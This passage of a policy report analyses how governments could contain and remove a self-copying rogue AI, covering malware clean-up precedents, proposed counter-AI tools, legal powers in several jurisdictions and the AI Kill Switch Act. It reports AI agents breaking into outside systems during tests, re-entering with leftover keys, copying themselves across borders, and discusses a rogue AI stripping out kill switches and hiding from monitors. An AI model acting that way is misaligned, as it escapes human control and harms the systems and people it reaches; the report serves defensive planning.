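Even partial containment makes removal much easier. If each copy would normally produce nine more per round, *g* is 10. Network restrictions that block 80% of those new copies reduce *g* to 2.8, so the clean-up has to remove only 64% of copies per round instead of 90%. This is the main reason to do as much removal as possible before lifting restrictions.

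The model assumes that every copy is equally easy to find. In practice, a clean-up removes the easiest ones first, so *r* tends to fall as the work goes on.

### What past clean-ups achieved

Governments and companies have often tried to remove malicious software from large numbers of computers. One of the best-organised attempts targeted PlugX, a spying program that spreads on USB sticks and that American officials attribute to hackers paid by the Chinese government. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia spent $7 to take over a network address that infected machines were still contacting for instructions. The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries* reports that 90,000 to 100,000 other addresses contacted it every day.

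Sekoia discovered that it could order the program to delete itself. It offered the method to national authorities rather than using it on its own, because changing other people's computers without permission might be illegal. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for data on infected networks, 22 were interested in removal and ten carried it out. The campaign sent removal commands to 5,539 addresses, about 6% of the number that had been connecting on a typical day.

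The FBI first tested the command to make sure it didn't affect anything else on the machines. The US Justice Department then obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024. By the time the last one expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had cleaned about 4,258 American computers and networks. *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (Schneier, 2025) cites an FBI count of at least 45,000 American IP addresses that had contacted the server since September 2023. One machine can use many addresses over time, so the FBI may have reached far more than a tenth of the infected machines, but nobody has published the true share. The command couldn't reach offline computers or copies on USB sticks.

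Getting permission took much longer than the technical work. Sekoia took a week to build the website through which countries could order removals, but the first American warrant came 11 months after the company had taken over the address. At a *g* of 2 per week, a single copy of a rogue AI would in theory have filled every computer in the world well before that warrant. An emergency would speed up the courts, but probably not in all of the 170 or so countries involved.

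PlugX was also an easy target, because it had a built-in delete command and nobody was defending it. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* describes a harder case, a network of more than 200,000 hacked routers, cameras and other devices. Its Chinese operators tried to stop the FBI's operation but failed. Such networks often depend on a few control servers that investigators can take over. Copies of a rogue AI that each have their own weights might not depend on any such servers.

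#### Infections that outlast the clean-up

Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads by itself between computers), began infecting Windows machines in November 2008, although Microsoft had already issued an update that closed the flaw it used. Within months an industry group had blocked most of the web addresses from which it took instructions, and its makers later abandoned it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used records of infected machines' attempts to get instructions and found that nearly a million were still infected six years later.

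In the median country, the number of machines infected with Conficker fell by 37% a year. At that rate, it takes about ten years to remove 99% of infections. Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national programmes to help internet providers warn their customers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster there. Providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. They would presumably work harder against a rogue AI, so removal would probably be faster. But many owners would still not know that their machines were infected.

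Some organisations also cleaned their machines and found them infected again after a restart. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, therefore published a "vaccination" tool along with its removal tool. Anyone removing a rogue AI would likewise have to fix the flaw that let it into each machine, or another copy could get in within the hour.

Mozi, which infects routers, video recorders and similar devices, has survived an even more direct attack. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its own makers or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that replaced the program with a harmless one. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still counted about 12,500 infected devices a day nearly two years later, although many people had considered Mozi finished. That is roughly as many as earlier studies found in 2019 and 2022.

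Half of the observed Mozi infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, yet the total stayed level because new infections replaced the lost ones. In the model's terms, *g* × (1 − *r*) was almost exactly 1. Every infected device carries the whole program and passes it on, and people keep connecting old devices with unfixed flaws. At one Pakistani internet provider, the number of infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014 after early September 2025. Nobody seems to have updated Mozi in years, whereas a rogue AI could look for new flaws as people fixed the old ones.

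The comparison exaggerates the danger in one respect, because a router can run Mozi but not a large language model, and the servers that can run one have professional staff. Mohammed and colleagues also found that 83 long-lasting devices, 0.02% of the total, appeared in the contact lists of 71% of the others. Removing a few well-connected machines might therefore disrupt a decentralised network much more than removing the same number at random.

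### Fighting a worm with a worm

Ordinary clean-ups are slow partly because people have to reach every machine or get its owner's permission. A program that spread by itself could skip both steps. In August 2003 somebody released a worm called Welchia to remove Blaster, another worm, which had infected more than 100,000 Windows computers in a week. Welchia broke in through the same flaw as Blaster, deleted Blaster and tried to download Microsoft's patch (Bekker, 2003, *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*).

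Welchia itself made computers unstable, and its constant search for new machines overloaded networks. Weaver (2003), in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, cited a report that the worm had made three quarters of the US Navy and Marine Corps network unusable, and thought this ended the case for defensive worms. In September, Welchia led the State Department to shut down, for about nine hours, the system that checks visa applicants' names, according to Nextgov (2003).

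Welchia's author had programmed it to delete itself when a computer restarted on or after 1 January 2004. Van Dussen (2004), in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, estimated that people had cleaned only 20% to 30% of the infected machines in the four months before that date, and reported that network traffic returned to normal after the worm expired. Blaster itself was still infecting new computers in the summer of 2004.

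### Digital vermin

Vermeer considers two modern versions of this idea, both using AI. He takes the first, "digital vermin", from his RAND colleague Edward Geist. The vermin would be simple programs that copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and keep the processors busy with useless calculations, leaving less computing power for the rogue AI.

They would need to be good at breaking into computers and staying there, and to modify themselves fast enough to keep up with the AI's attempts to remove them. Vermeer assumes that people could meet the first requirement, because a rogue AI this dangerous would only exist in a world where AI was already very good at hacking. He is unsure about the second, since a capable AI might adapt faster, or might already have fixed the security flaws in the machines it controls.

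Even successful vermin might not achieve much. If they filled half of the machines that copies could spread to, the number of new copies would halve. A *g* of 10 would fall to 5.5, and the clean-up would still have to remove 82% of copies per round. Fixing the security flaws on those machines would slow the AI just as much, and the owners could still use them.

Vermeer would ideally include a kill switch in the vermin but regards it as optional, because stopping the AI might matter more than what happens afterwards, and because the AI could discover the switch and use it against them. Welchia's expiry date did more to remove it than months of clean-up, so leaving out a switch seems a serious mistake. But a switch might not work for long in a program that rewrites itself. If a copying error removed the switch from a few of the vermin, those few would survive its use and keep multiplying.

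### Hunter/killer AI

The other proposal is an AI that would follow the rogue AI from machine to machine and delete it. This "hunter/killer" AI would need hacking skills similar to the rogue AI's, the ability to beat an opponent that adapts, and reliable obedience to people. Vermeer suspects the last two may be incompatible. The hunter/killer AI could lose if it had to wait for human approval, but giving it as much freedom as its opponent could turn it into a second rogue AI.

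The hunter AI's main advantage would be computing power. The rogue AI has to rely on hacked machines, whereas governments could give the hunter whole data centres. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions that keep the hunter under control. He calls AI tools highly speculative, but somewhat more likely to work than a nuclear pulse or a global internet shutdown. Gruetzemacher would use them mainly for removal, because they can't immediately cut off the power and networks the rogue AI depends on.

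A hunter that stayed under control could still do a lot of harm by mistake. Suppose it checks a million machines, 100 of which contain the rogue AI, and wrongly flags one clean machine in a thousand. It would wipe about 1,000 clean machines, some of which might belong to hospitals, to remove 100 infected ones. The rogue AI could also capture the hunter and learn its methods. Other governments might see the hunter as a cyberattack, given that most countries with PlugX infections didn't take up even a tested command that only deleted the malware.

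A more cautious version would not be able to spread. Cloud companies could install a search program on their own servers, have it report suspicious files to staff, and set it to expire after a few weeks unless somebody renewed it. It would miss machines whose owners refused to take part, but most of the servers that can run a large model belong to companies that could install it. It would also carry little risk of escaping and be much easier to test in advance.

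### Deciding when to reconnect

Officials would be tempted to reconnect once searchers stopped finding copies. Suppose that containment has stopped all spreading and 1,000 copies remain. Each search finds 90% of the 900 that are easy to detect, but only 10% of the 100 that are well hidden:

| Search | Copies found | Copies left |
|---|---|---|
| First | 820 | 180 |
| Second | 90 | 90 |
| Third | 16 | 74 |

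Almost three quarters of the hidden copies are still there, although the falling numbers make the job look nearly finished. If officials lifted the restrictions and the copies began doubling every week, there would be 1,000 again in a little under four weeks.

Two independent searches would give a better estimate of how many infected machines remain. Suppose one team finds 60 infected machines, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's machines, so it probably found about half of the total, which suggests a total of 100. Together the teams found 80, so about 20 are still missing. The real number could be higher, because copies one team misses are often hard for the other to find too. The teams should therefore use very different methods. In the Mozi study, one method of counting infected devices found 172,706 that another had missed.

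Random inspections are of limited use for confirming that no copies remain. If inspectors check 30,000 machines out of a million and find no copies, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one machine in 10,000 is infected, but that could still leave about 100 copies.

Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a "safe mode" for tests, possibly with a special version for AI data centres. Officials could then reconnect one region and watch it before reconnecting the next. If one copy survived, the number of copies doubled every week, and monitors would probably notice once there were 50, officials would have to watch for about six weeks. This would detect only active copies, since a dormant one could wait for years.

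Since officials cannot be certain, they would have to compare the cost of each restriction with the risk of lifting it. Suppose a relapse would cost $1 trillion. Keeping the whole United States offline costs about $120 billion a week, using the higher of the earlier estimates, so another week is worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of a relapse by at least 12 percentage points. If limiting outbound data from AI servers costs $1 billion a week, another week of that limit needs to reduce the probability by only 0.1 percentage points.

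Strict verification therefore makes more sense for restrictions that do little harm than for the most harmful ones. Officials could restore electricity first, then communications for hospitals, government, banks and food suppliers, which broadly matches Gruetzemacher's priorities for recovery. Ordinary internet service could follow region by region, on machines with new passwords and the latest security fixes. The limits on AI servers could stay for months or even years, because a forgotten copy of a large model would most easily start again there.

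## The plans and legal powers governments have now

Somebody would have to order all of these measures, and in most countries it isn't clear who. No government appears to have published a plan for stopping a rogue AI that runs in many countries. Officials would have to rely mostly on laws written for wars, floods, cyberattacks and unsafe products, and those laws differ a good deal:

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
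|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for loss of control | None published | None published | Developers must plan; no public plan for governments | General emergency plan that lists AI incidents |
| Who would lead | Unclear; several agencies share cyber incidents | The government's crisis committee | The AI Office for developers, national governments for emergencies | Central government |
| Who can order a shutdown | Courts, and the president in some cases | Ministers, through emergency regulations | National governments; the European Commission can restrict sales of a model | Central government |
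| Rehearsal | A 2024 exercise on an AI-related cyberattack | None known | None known | None known |

None of the four can order the shutdown of machines in another country, although a developer that obeys an order at home can also switch off its own servers abroad.

### Older American powers

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the US government could handle three emergencies: an AI that escapes control while automating AI research, the theft of a powerful model's weights, and a public model that helps people make biological weapons. It found gaps in the government's ability to detect threats, pass on warnings and respond. A developer that noticed an alarming ability during training, outside a formal safety test, might have no duty to report it. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not see why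 it was dangerous. The National Preparedness Report, which reviews the country's readiness for disasters, didn't mention AI risks.

The second gap is almost exactly what went wrong in Australia two years later, when staff treated OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal as a report of an ordinary security flaw.

Other parts of the study are out of date because they build on reporting duties from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The study also offers little for dealing with an AI that is already running outside its developer's systems. For the first 48 hours, Wasil and colleagues recommend halting development, securing the weights and gathering experts, and in each case they assume that the developer still controls the model. They think the government has few options if the weights have already spread, so they concentrate on preventing theft.

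Several older powers might still help in such a case, though Congress didn't design any of them for it:

| Power | What triggers it | What it allows | Why it may not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, section 706 | The president proclaims a war or threat of war | Closing facilities for communication by wire | An AI with no state behind it may not count as a threat of war |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Blocking transactions that involve foreign interests | The AI may have escaped from an American company and be running on American machines |
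| Federal Power Act, section 215A | The president declares a grid security emergency | Orders to protect or restore the electricity grid | An AI that merely uses electricity doesn't threaten the grid |
| Export controls | A Commerce Department decision | Restricting foreigners' access to a technology | They depend on a company that obeys and can comply |
| Search warrants | A judge's approval | Deleting malicious software from hacked computers | Investigators need to know what to delete and how |

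Section 706 is the closest thing the president has to a legal power to shut down the internet. Congress wrote it for telephones and telegraphs, and no president has used it on the internet. If a president did so in a real emergency, the order would probably stand for a few days, since courts are slow to overrule such decisions. But network companies' lawyers might spend the first day deciding whether the order was valid.

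Export controls are the only power in the table that the government has already used to restrict a leading AI model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the Commerce Department issued its June order against the company after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, and the department lifted the controls later that month. The case shows that officials can get a cooperative company to take its best models offline without a new law.

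It is also unsettled which agency would lead. A 2016 presidential directive divided responsibility for serious cyber incidents among the FBI, which investigates; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps victims protect their systems; and the intelligence agencies. None of them is responsible for analysing an unfamiliar AI model, which the players in RAND's exercise badly wanted someone to do. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, would be a natural choice, but it has no emergency powers.

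The US government has practised a little for attacks involving AI. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes a four-hour exercise that CISA's partnership with industry held in June 2024. More than 50 AI experts from the US government, international government offices and companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI worked on how government and industry could share information about an attack. CISA didn't disclose the scenario, but an official said it explored the "threats we are seeing now", so it probably wasn't a rogue AI spreading between countries.

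### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026 would be the first federal law written for this problem. It would require companies to be able to stop a model producing output, cut off its users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the model down. In an emergency, the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order any of these steps.

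The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a company only if its AI system took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and if the company offers that system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The department would review these definitions within 90 days and then every year, and would have to consider, among other things, how developers make their weights available.

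An order requires a "covered incident", which can be any of four things:

- The AI, or somebody else, interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The AI does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The AI hides an ability, an intention or an action from a system meant to monitor it or shut it down.
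- The AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for instance by getting access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second of these requires any harm. That is sensible for an AI that may be spreading quietly, and much better than waiting for deaths. But the department must first determine that an incident "has occurred". In the earlier $5 trillion example, a 5% probability was enough to justify shutting down several cloud regions, but no official could honestly determine at that probability that an incident had occurred. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the department to consider rules under which companies would slow or restrict a model on evidence of a "credible risk".

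The procedure after that is quick on paper. The department consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, then issues an order proportionate to the incident. The company must carry it out and, as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and activity records, warn users and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks, visiting the site if necessary. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but asking doesn't suspend the order, and the request is treated as denied if the department hasn't answered within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Enforcing the order before hearing objections is probably right when an AI might copy itself within the hour, and the preserved records would help investigators find out what it had done.

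Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That would ruin the smallest companies covered, which might earn $1.4 million a day from their AI. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so refusing would cost it less than 15% of its revenue. The department can also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, which may be the more serious threat for a large developer.

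At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu will become chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, which should help the bill's chances later. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, deals with transparency, audits and incident reporting. As introduced, it would stop states from creating new duties in those areas. The revised bill would keep stricter state laws, according to a summary that one of its sponsors published on 19 November, but its text hadn't appeared by the end of the month.

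### Incidents the Act would miss

The Act might not have applied to the incident that happened a few days before it. It only covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and their main model wasn't yet available to customers. A government lawyer could argue that the agents left the test once they entered another company's servers. OpenAI's lawyers would presumably disagree, and it seems unwise to wait until an emergency to settle the question.

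The Act would also miss many smaller models. Training the 27-billion-weight model that copied itself in Palisade's experiments would have taken about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, on the earlier assumption of 20 trillion tokens. An A100 chip working at 40% of its rated speed would need about 7.2 million hours for that, which at $1.50 an hour costs roughly $11 million, about a ninth of the threshold. Because the threshold is in dollars, falling computing prices would let developers train steadily more capable models without crossing it, unless the department kept adjusting the definition.

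Even a model well above the threshold could be out of reach. Colgan and colleagues complain that proposals neglect how anyone would carry out a shutdown, and their example of the agent at a leased data centre shows what this means for the Act. Suppose that CISA finds out about the agent and wants to stop it:

1. It can give an order to the developer of the underlying model, which probably meets all three conditions. But the developer has no control over the agent or the machines running it.
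2. It could turn to the mid-sized firm that built the agent. That firm almost certainly doesn't earn $500 million from it, so the Act doesn't apply.
3. The data-centre operator could switch off the machines within minutes, but it rents out space and power and doesn't offer an AI system to anyone. The Act doesn't apply to it either.

CISA would have the authority to decide, but it couldn't give orders to anyone able to do much about the AI, so it would have to go to court. Extending the emergency power to cover data-centre operators and cloud companies would fix much of this, because they can cut off a customer without knowing anything about its AI.

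The department might instead require developers to build a remote shutdown into every copy they license. This would make it possible to shut down the agent, but the main objection to the bill applies most strongly to this requirement. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the kill switch to an encryption chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let other people exploit that access. The article argues that a compulsory off switch would likewise give attackers a way to disable the AI that banks, power grids and water systems increasingly depend on.

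This worry seems overstated for models on the developer's own servers. Anthropic switched off two models in June without any new mechanism, because whoever runs the servers can always stop them. But a remote switch inside thousands of customers' systems would create a way in that doesn't exist today. A capable rogue AI would also have a strong reason to find the switch and remove it from its own copies, so the switch might disable only the copies that hadn't gone rogue.

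CyberScoop also predicts that foreign governments will avoid American AI if Washington can have it turned off. Washington has already done this once, briefly, under the export controls, so the bill would formalise a risk that foreign customers already run. The article is more convincing when it says that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous an agent is. It proposes compulsory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules instead. These might well prevent some escapes, but they wouldn't give officials any way to respond to one.

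Supporters make a narrower claim for the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that slips out of control. The bill is a reasonable and fairly cheap way to make sure that the largest developers can turn off their own products. Its only provision about other countries lets the department investigate abroad where the law allows.

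### What the companies have promised and planned

For now, the US government relies on voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must hire auditors a month before it is clear exactly what the auditors should check.

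Good auditors might discover that a company's monitoring or shutdown system doesn't work. But the accord is voluntary, so it gives officials no power to order a shutdown, and companies haven't kept all their earlier promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but eight failed to do so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, because it didn't think it would help for one company to stop alone.

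AI companies are making their own plans. Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have run through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts banks, telecommunications, power or water, according to *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, Tom's Hardware's summary of Curi's (2026) report, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. The summary adds that many people in the industry expect a major incident within six to 12 months. Nobody can check that forecast yet, and people who work on AI all day may overestimate how soon it will cause a disaster, but executives take the possibility seriously enough to spend time on it.

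A company that plans well for an angry public could still be bad at stopping the AI. Because the planning is private, a developer and a government could also each rely on the other to act, and not find out until they needed help. The developer might assume that the government will handle cloud companies and foreign governments, while officials assume that the developer has "something to stop them", as Axios quotes Trump saying of AI systems.

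### The United Kingdom's broad emergency powers

British ministers have the clearest power to order a shutdown at home, although Parliament didn't create it with AI in mind. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare in the country, including by disrupting energy, water, money, communications or health services. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, so ministers could use them to order a data-centre operator to turn off a customer's servers or a utility to disconnect a site. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Under separate legislation, ministers can have the communications regulator suspend a network or service to protect public safety or national security.

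Ministers have to show that the need is urgent and that existing laws are too slow or too weak. That shouldn't be difficult with a rogue AI in a hospital's computers. The Act would be harder to use against an AI that runs on a server near London and attacks only hospitals in Kenya. The Act requires a threat to the United Kingdom, so ministers would have to argue that the AI would soon turn to British targets. If the AI ran in Kenya and attacked British hospitals, the Act would clearly apply, but the regulations would have no force in Kenya.

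No government has used these powers, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. Civil servants would be drafting the regulations for the first time, and most of them don't know the technology well. Britain has an advantage in AISI, which could help ministers understand what they were dealing with, but it can only advise and can't give orders.

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair (*We need to draw a line in the sand*). A standing committee should make it easier to decide before an emergency who will be in charge, if it spends time on that. Burnham doesn't appear to want a British AI law soon. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that he indicated international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in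 September.

### The European Union's rules for developers

The EU has the most detailed binding rules on loss of control, but they govern how companies develop and sell models. The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 describes how to meet these duties. According to Zhang and colleagues, the code singles out four dangers: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

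A developer that follows the code has to define levels of risk according to what its models can do, including at least one level that no current model has reached. It must also estimate when its models might reach that level. In principle, this gives officials some warning before there is a model that can reliably replicate itself. The code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it have to show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

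Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the American bill's maximum daily fine. These powers are a strong incentive for a company that wants to sell in Europe, but they aren't much use in the first hours of an emergency, because withdrawing a product from sale doesn't stop rogue copies that were never sold.

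The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The 27-billion-weight model that copied itself across three borders in Palisade's test would have needed about a third of that. The Commission can also designate smaller models, but only if it knows about them. Models of this kind could therefore fall outside both the European duties and the proposed American ones.

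If copies of the AI were running in a data centre in Frankfurt, the German authorities would have to act. National security remains each member state's responsibility, so the EU could coordinate the 27 governments but couldn't order anyone to shut the machines down. Copies might move from one member state to another faster than their governments could agree on a common response.

### China's four-phase system

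China is unusual in having put AI in its general emergency plan. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the dangers that call for monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Chinese universities, describe how the country's emergency law divides every response into four phases:

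| Phase | What it could involve for a rogue AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Developers decide in advance what they will do if a model shows a dangerous ability |
| Monitoring and early warning | Cloud companies watch for signs that an AI is copying itself |
| Response and rescue | Developers restrict the model, and cloud companies cut off its computing power |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigators work out what failed, and agencies rehearse past incidents |

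The right-hand column lists suggestions by Zhang and colleagues, not existing duties. The closest official document is a set of emergency guidelines for generative AI that a national standards committee issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and suggest what providers should do in each phase. They cover cyberattacks that use AI and tampering with models, but they are written for companies offering AI services, and a copy on a hacked server has no such company managing it.

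The binding rules are even narrower. Before release, companies whose public AI services could influence opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment, which deals largely with political content, discrimination and individual rights. A draft standard from February 2024 told developers to pay attention to AI that might replicate itself. The final version, from April 2025, has 31 categories of risk, and Zhang and colleagues still think regulators need to add tests for catastrophic ones. The same committee's broader safety framework did make preventing loss of control a principle in September 2025, but it isn't binding either.

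China's main advantage is probably its control over networks. Its Cybersecurity Law lets the government temporarily restrict communications in a particular region during a major security incident, if the State Council (the cabinet) approves. Three state-owned companies run most of the country's networks, so officials wouldn't have to persuade dozens of private owners. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the government cut off most internet access there for about ten months. Like other national shutdowns, that one was aimed at people, not software.

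Chinese regulators recently acted quickly to restrict an AI agent. In early 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw became popular with Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national cyber-response team warned in March that it might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important business data, and regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. Most governments would respond more slowly, although in this case the users wanted to obey and the agent wasn't trying to resist.

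Outsiders find it much harder to judge whether Chinese developers are prepared. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published their risk evaluation results. Seventeen companies promised in December 2024 to test their models for safety and deal promptly with problems, and more have joined since. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments has published the safety framework it promised.

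### Agreements between governments

Because every national power stops at the border, several governments and the United Nations called for international arrangements in November 2026:

| Initiative | Status in early December 2026 | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Signed on 9 November by six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
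| UN framework on AI risks | Proposed on 23 November by Secretary-General António Guterres | Common rules and independent oversight, within a year |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed on 30 November by Burnham | Principles on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks |

The alerts in the Paris Call are the most immediately useful item. If a developer finds that its agents have broken into a foreign agency, that agency's government needs to hear quickly from someone it will listen to. But *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that the text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't, so neither of the two countries with the most AI chips has promised to warn the others.

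The main argument for Guterres's proposal is that the UN could bring the United States and China into the same agreement, but the UN is also the slowest route. *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (Al Jazeera, 2026) describes a call for countries to negotiate, with no text for them to sign. Burnham intends to pursue the Manchester Compact through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The G20 includes both countries and is small enough to negotiate in, but its declarations don't bind its members.

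None of these initiatives is known to include a duty to switch off machines at another country's request, which is what a government facing copies abroad would need most. The closest thing in force is probably the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the United States, Britain and most EU countries have joined but China has not. Each member keeps a 24-hour contact point, and members can ask one another to preserve computer data before it is deleted. An investigator in Washington could use this to save the records of a hacked server in Warsaw within hours. Turning the server off would still depend on Polish law and the Polish authorities' willingness to help.

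## Preparations that could make the options less costly

Governments could close many of these gaps fairly cheaply, but only before an emergency. If contacts, procedures and supplies were already in place, officials could use milder measures sooner, and harsher measures would kill fewer people.

### Noticing trouble and passing it on

In July 2025 Somani and colleagues published a broad list of recommendations for governments and AI developers. They had found no agreement on which AI abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Nobody had set a clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. The table covers all 12 recommendations, next to failures they might have prevented or reduced:

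| Recommendation | Failure it addresses | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A shared definition of loss of control, with criteria for detecting it | Services Australia treated an AI breach as an ordinary security flaw | Experts disagree about the signs |
| More reliable standard tests of models | Officials can't tell how soon a model could replicate dependably | Models may behave differently during tests |
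| Sharing information and tracking computing power | Nobody knows where copies could be running | Open-weight models run unobserved |
| Escalation procedures at developers, with regular drills | OpenAI's on-call staff let testing continue after the June alert | Pausing costs the company money |
| Compulsory reporting, and protection for staff who disclose dangers | OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about a breach it had recorded | Somebody has to notice the incident first |
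| Coordination between sectors and countries | Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nothing for nine days | Rival companies and governments distrust each other |
| Fast, flexible containment, and research into new methods | Agents got back into OpenAI's systems with leftover keys | It may fail if the AI already controls a lot of resources |
| Better alignment, security and safety culture, including documented arguments that a model is safe | A model outside its developer's servers is very hard to stop | No help once the weights are public |

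The shared criteria look like the best value. The Institute for Security and Technology has since proposed seven indicators, including "scheming", which means covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to behave. A specialist could use these, but the person reading a government inbox needs something simpler. In the Medicare case, it would have been enough to ask whether anyone had asked the AI to do what it did. If the answer was no, the email should have gone to the AI Safety Institute the same day. Even if a country received 1,000 such reports a year and each took two hours to check, one person working full-time could check nearly all of them.

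Keeping records for longer would also be cheap. *Signals in the Noise* recommends that policymakers check whether existing data retention rules cover traffic relevant to AI. OpenAI found the Medicare breach 54 days later because it still had records of old training runs. A cloud company that deleted its traffic records after 30 days would have had nothing left to search. The drawback is privacy, since the same records show what innocent customers were doing. It would therefore be sensible to keep addresses and traffic volumes but not message content.

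The same paper recommends testing mixed teams of AI and security specialists in a real deployment. A team that has only worked on staged incidents won't know how many odd but harmless events a large network produces every day.

Gruetzemacher thinks that, without much stronger regulation, only developers are likely to stop a hostile AI while mild, local measures are still enough. He therefore wants each developer to have its own plan for loss of control, with internal circuit breakers. That is probably right for the strongest commercial models, but developers' plans would do little about a model that somebody has downloaded and modified. Cloud companies would need their own plans for that case.

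### Contacts that people have tried out

Several of the delays described above happened because people didn't know whom to call. During the WannaCry attack of May 2017, malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. According to Chatham House, a research institute in London, some British hospital organisations shut down their own systems as a precaution because they hadn't received central advice early enough. The attack cost the National Health Service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name.

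The players in RAND's exercise noted that many robots and other connected machines come from abroad, so a list of domestic companies wouldn't be enough. Some also suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, because a remote command might not work on a machine the AI had already taken over.

A list of telephone numbers is only a start, because people change jobs and don't always answer at night. Suppose a warning has to pass through five people, and each has a 90% chance of acting on it within an hour. All five would do so only 59% of the time. If drills raised each person's chance to 98%, the figure would be 90%. Removing two people from the chain would also help and would cost nothing.

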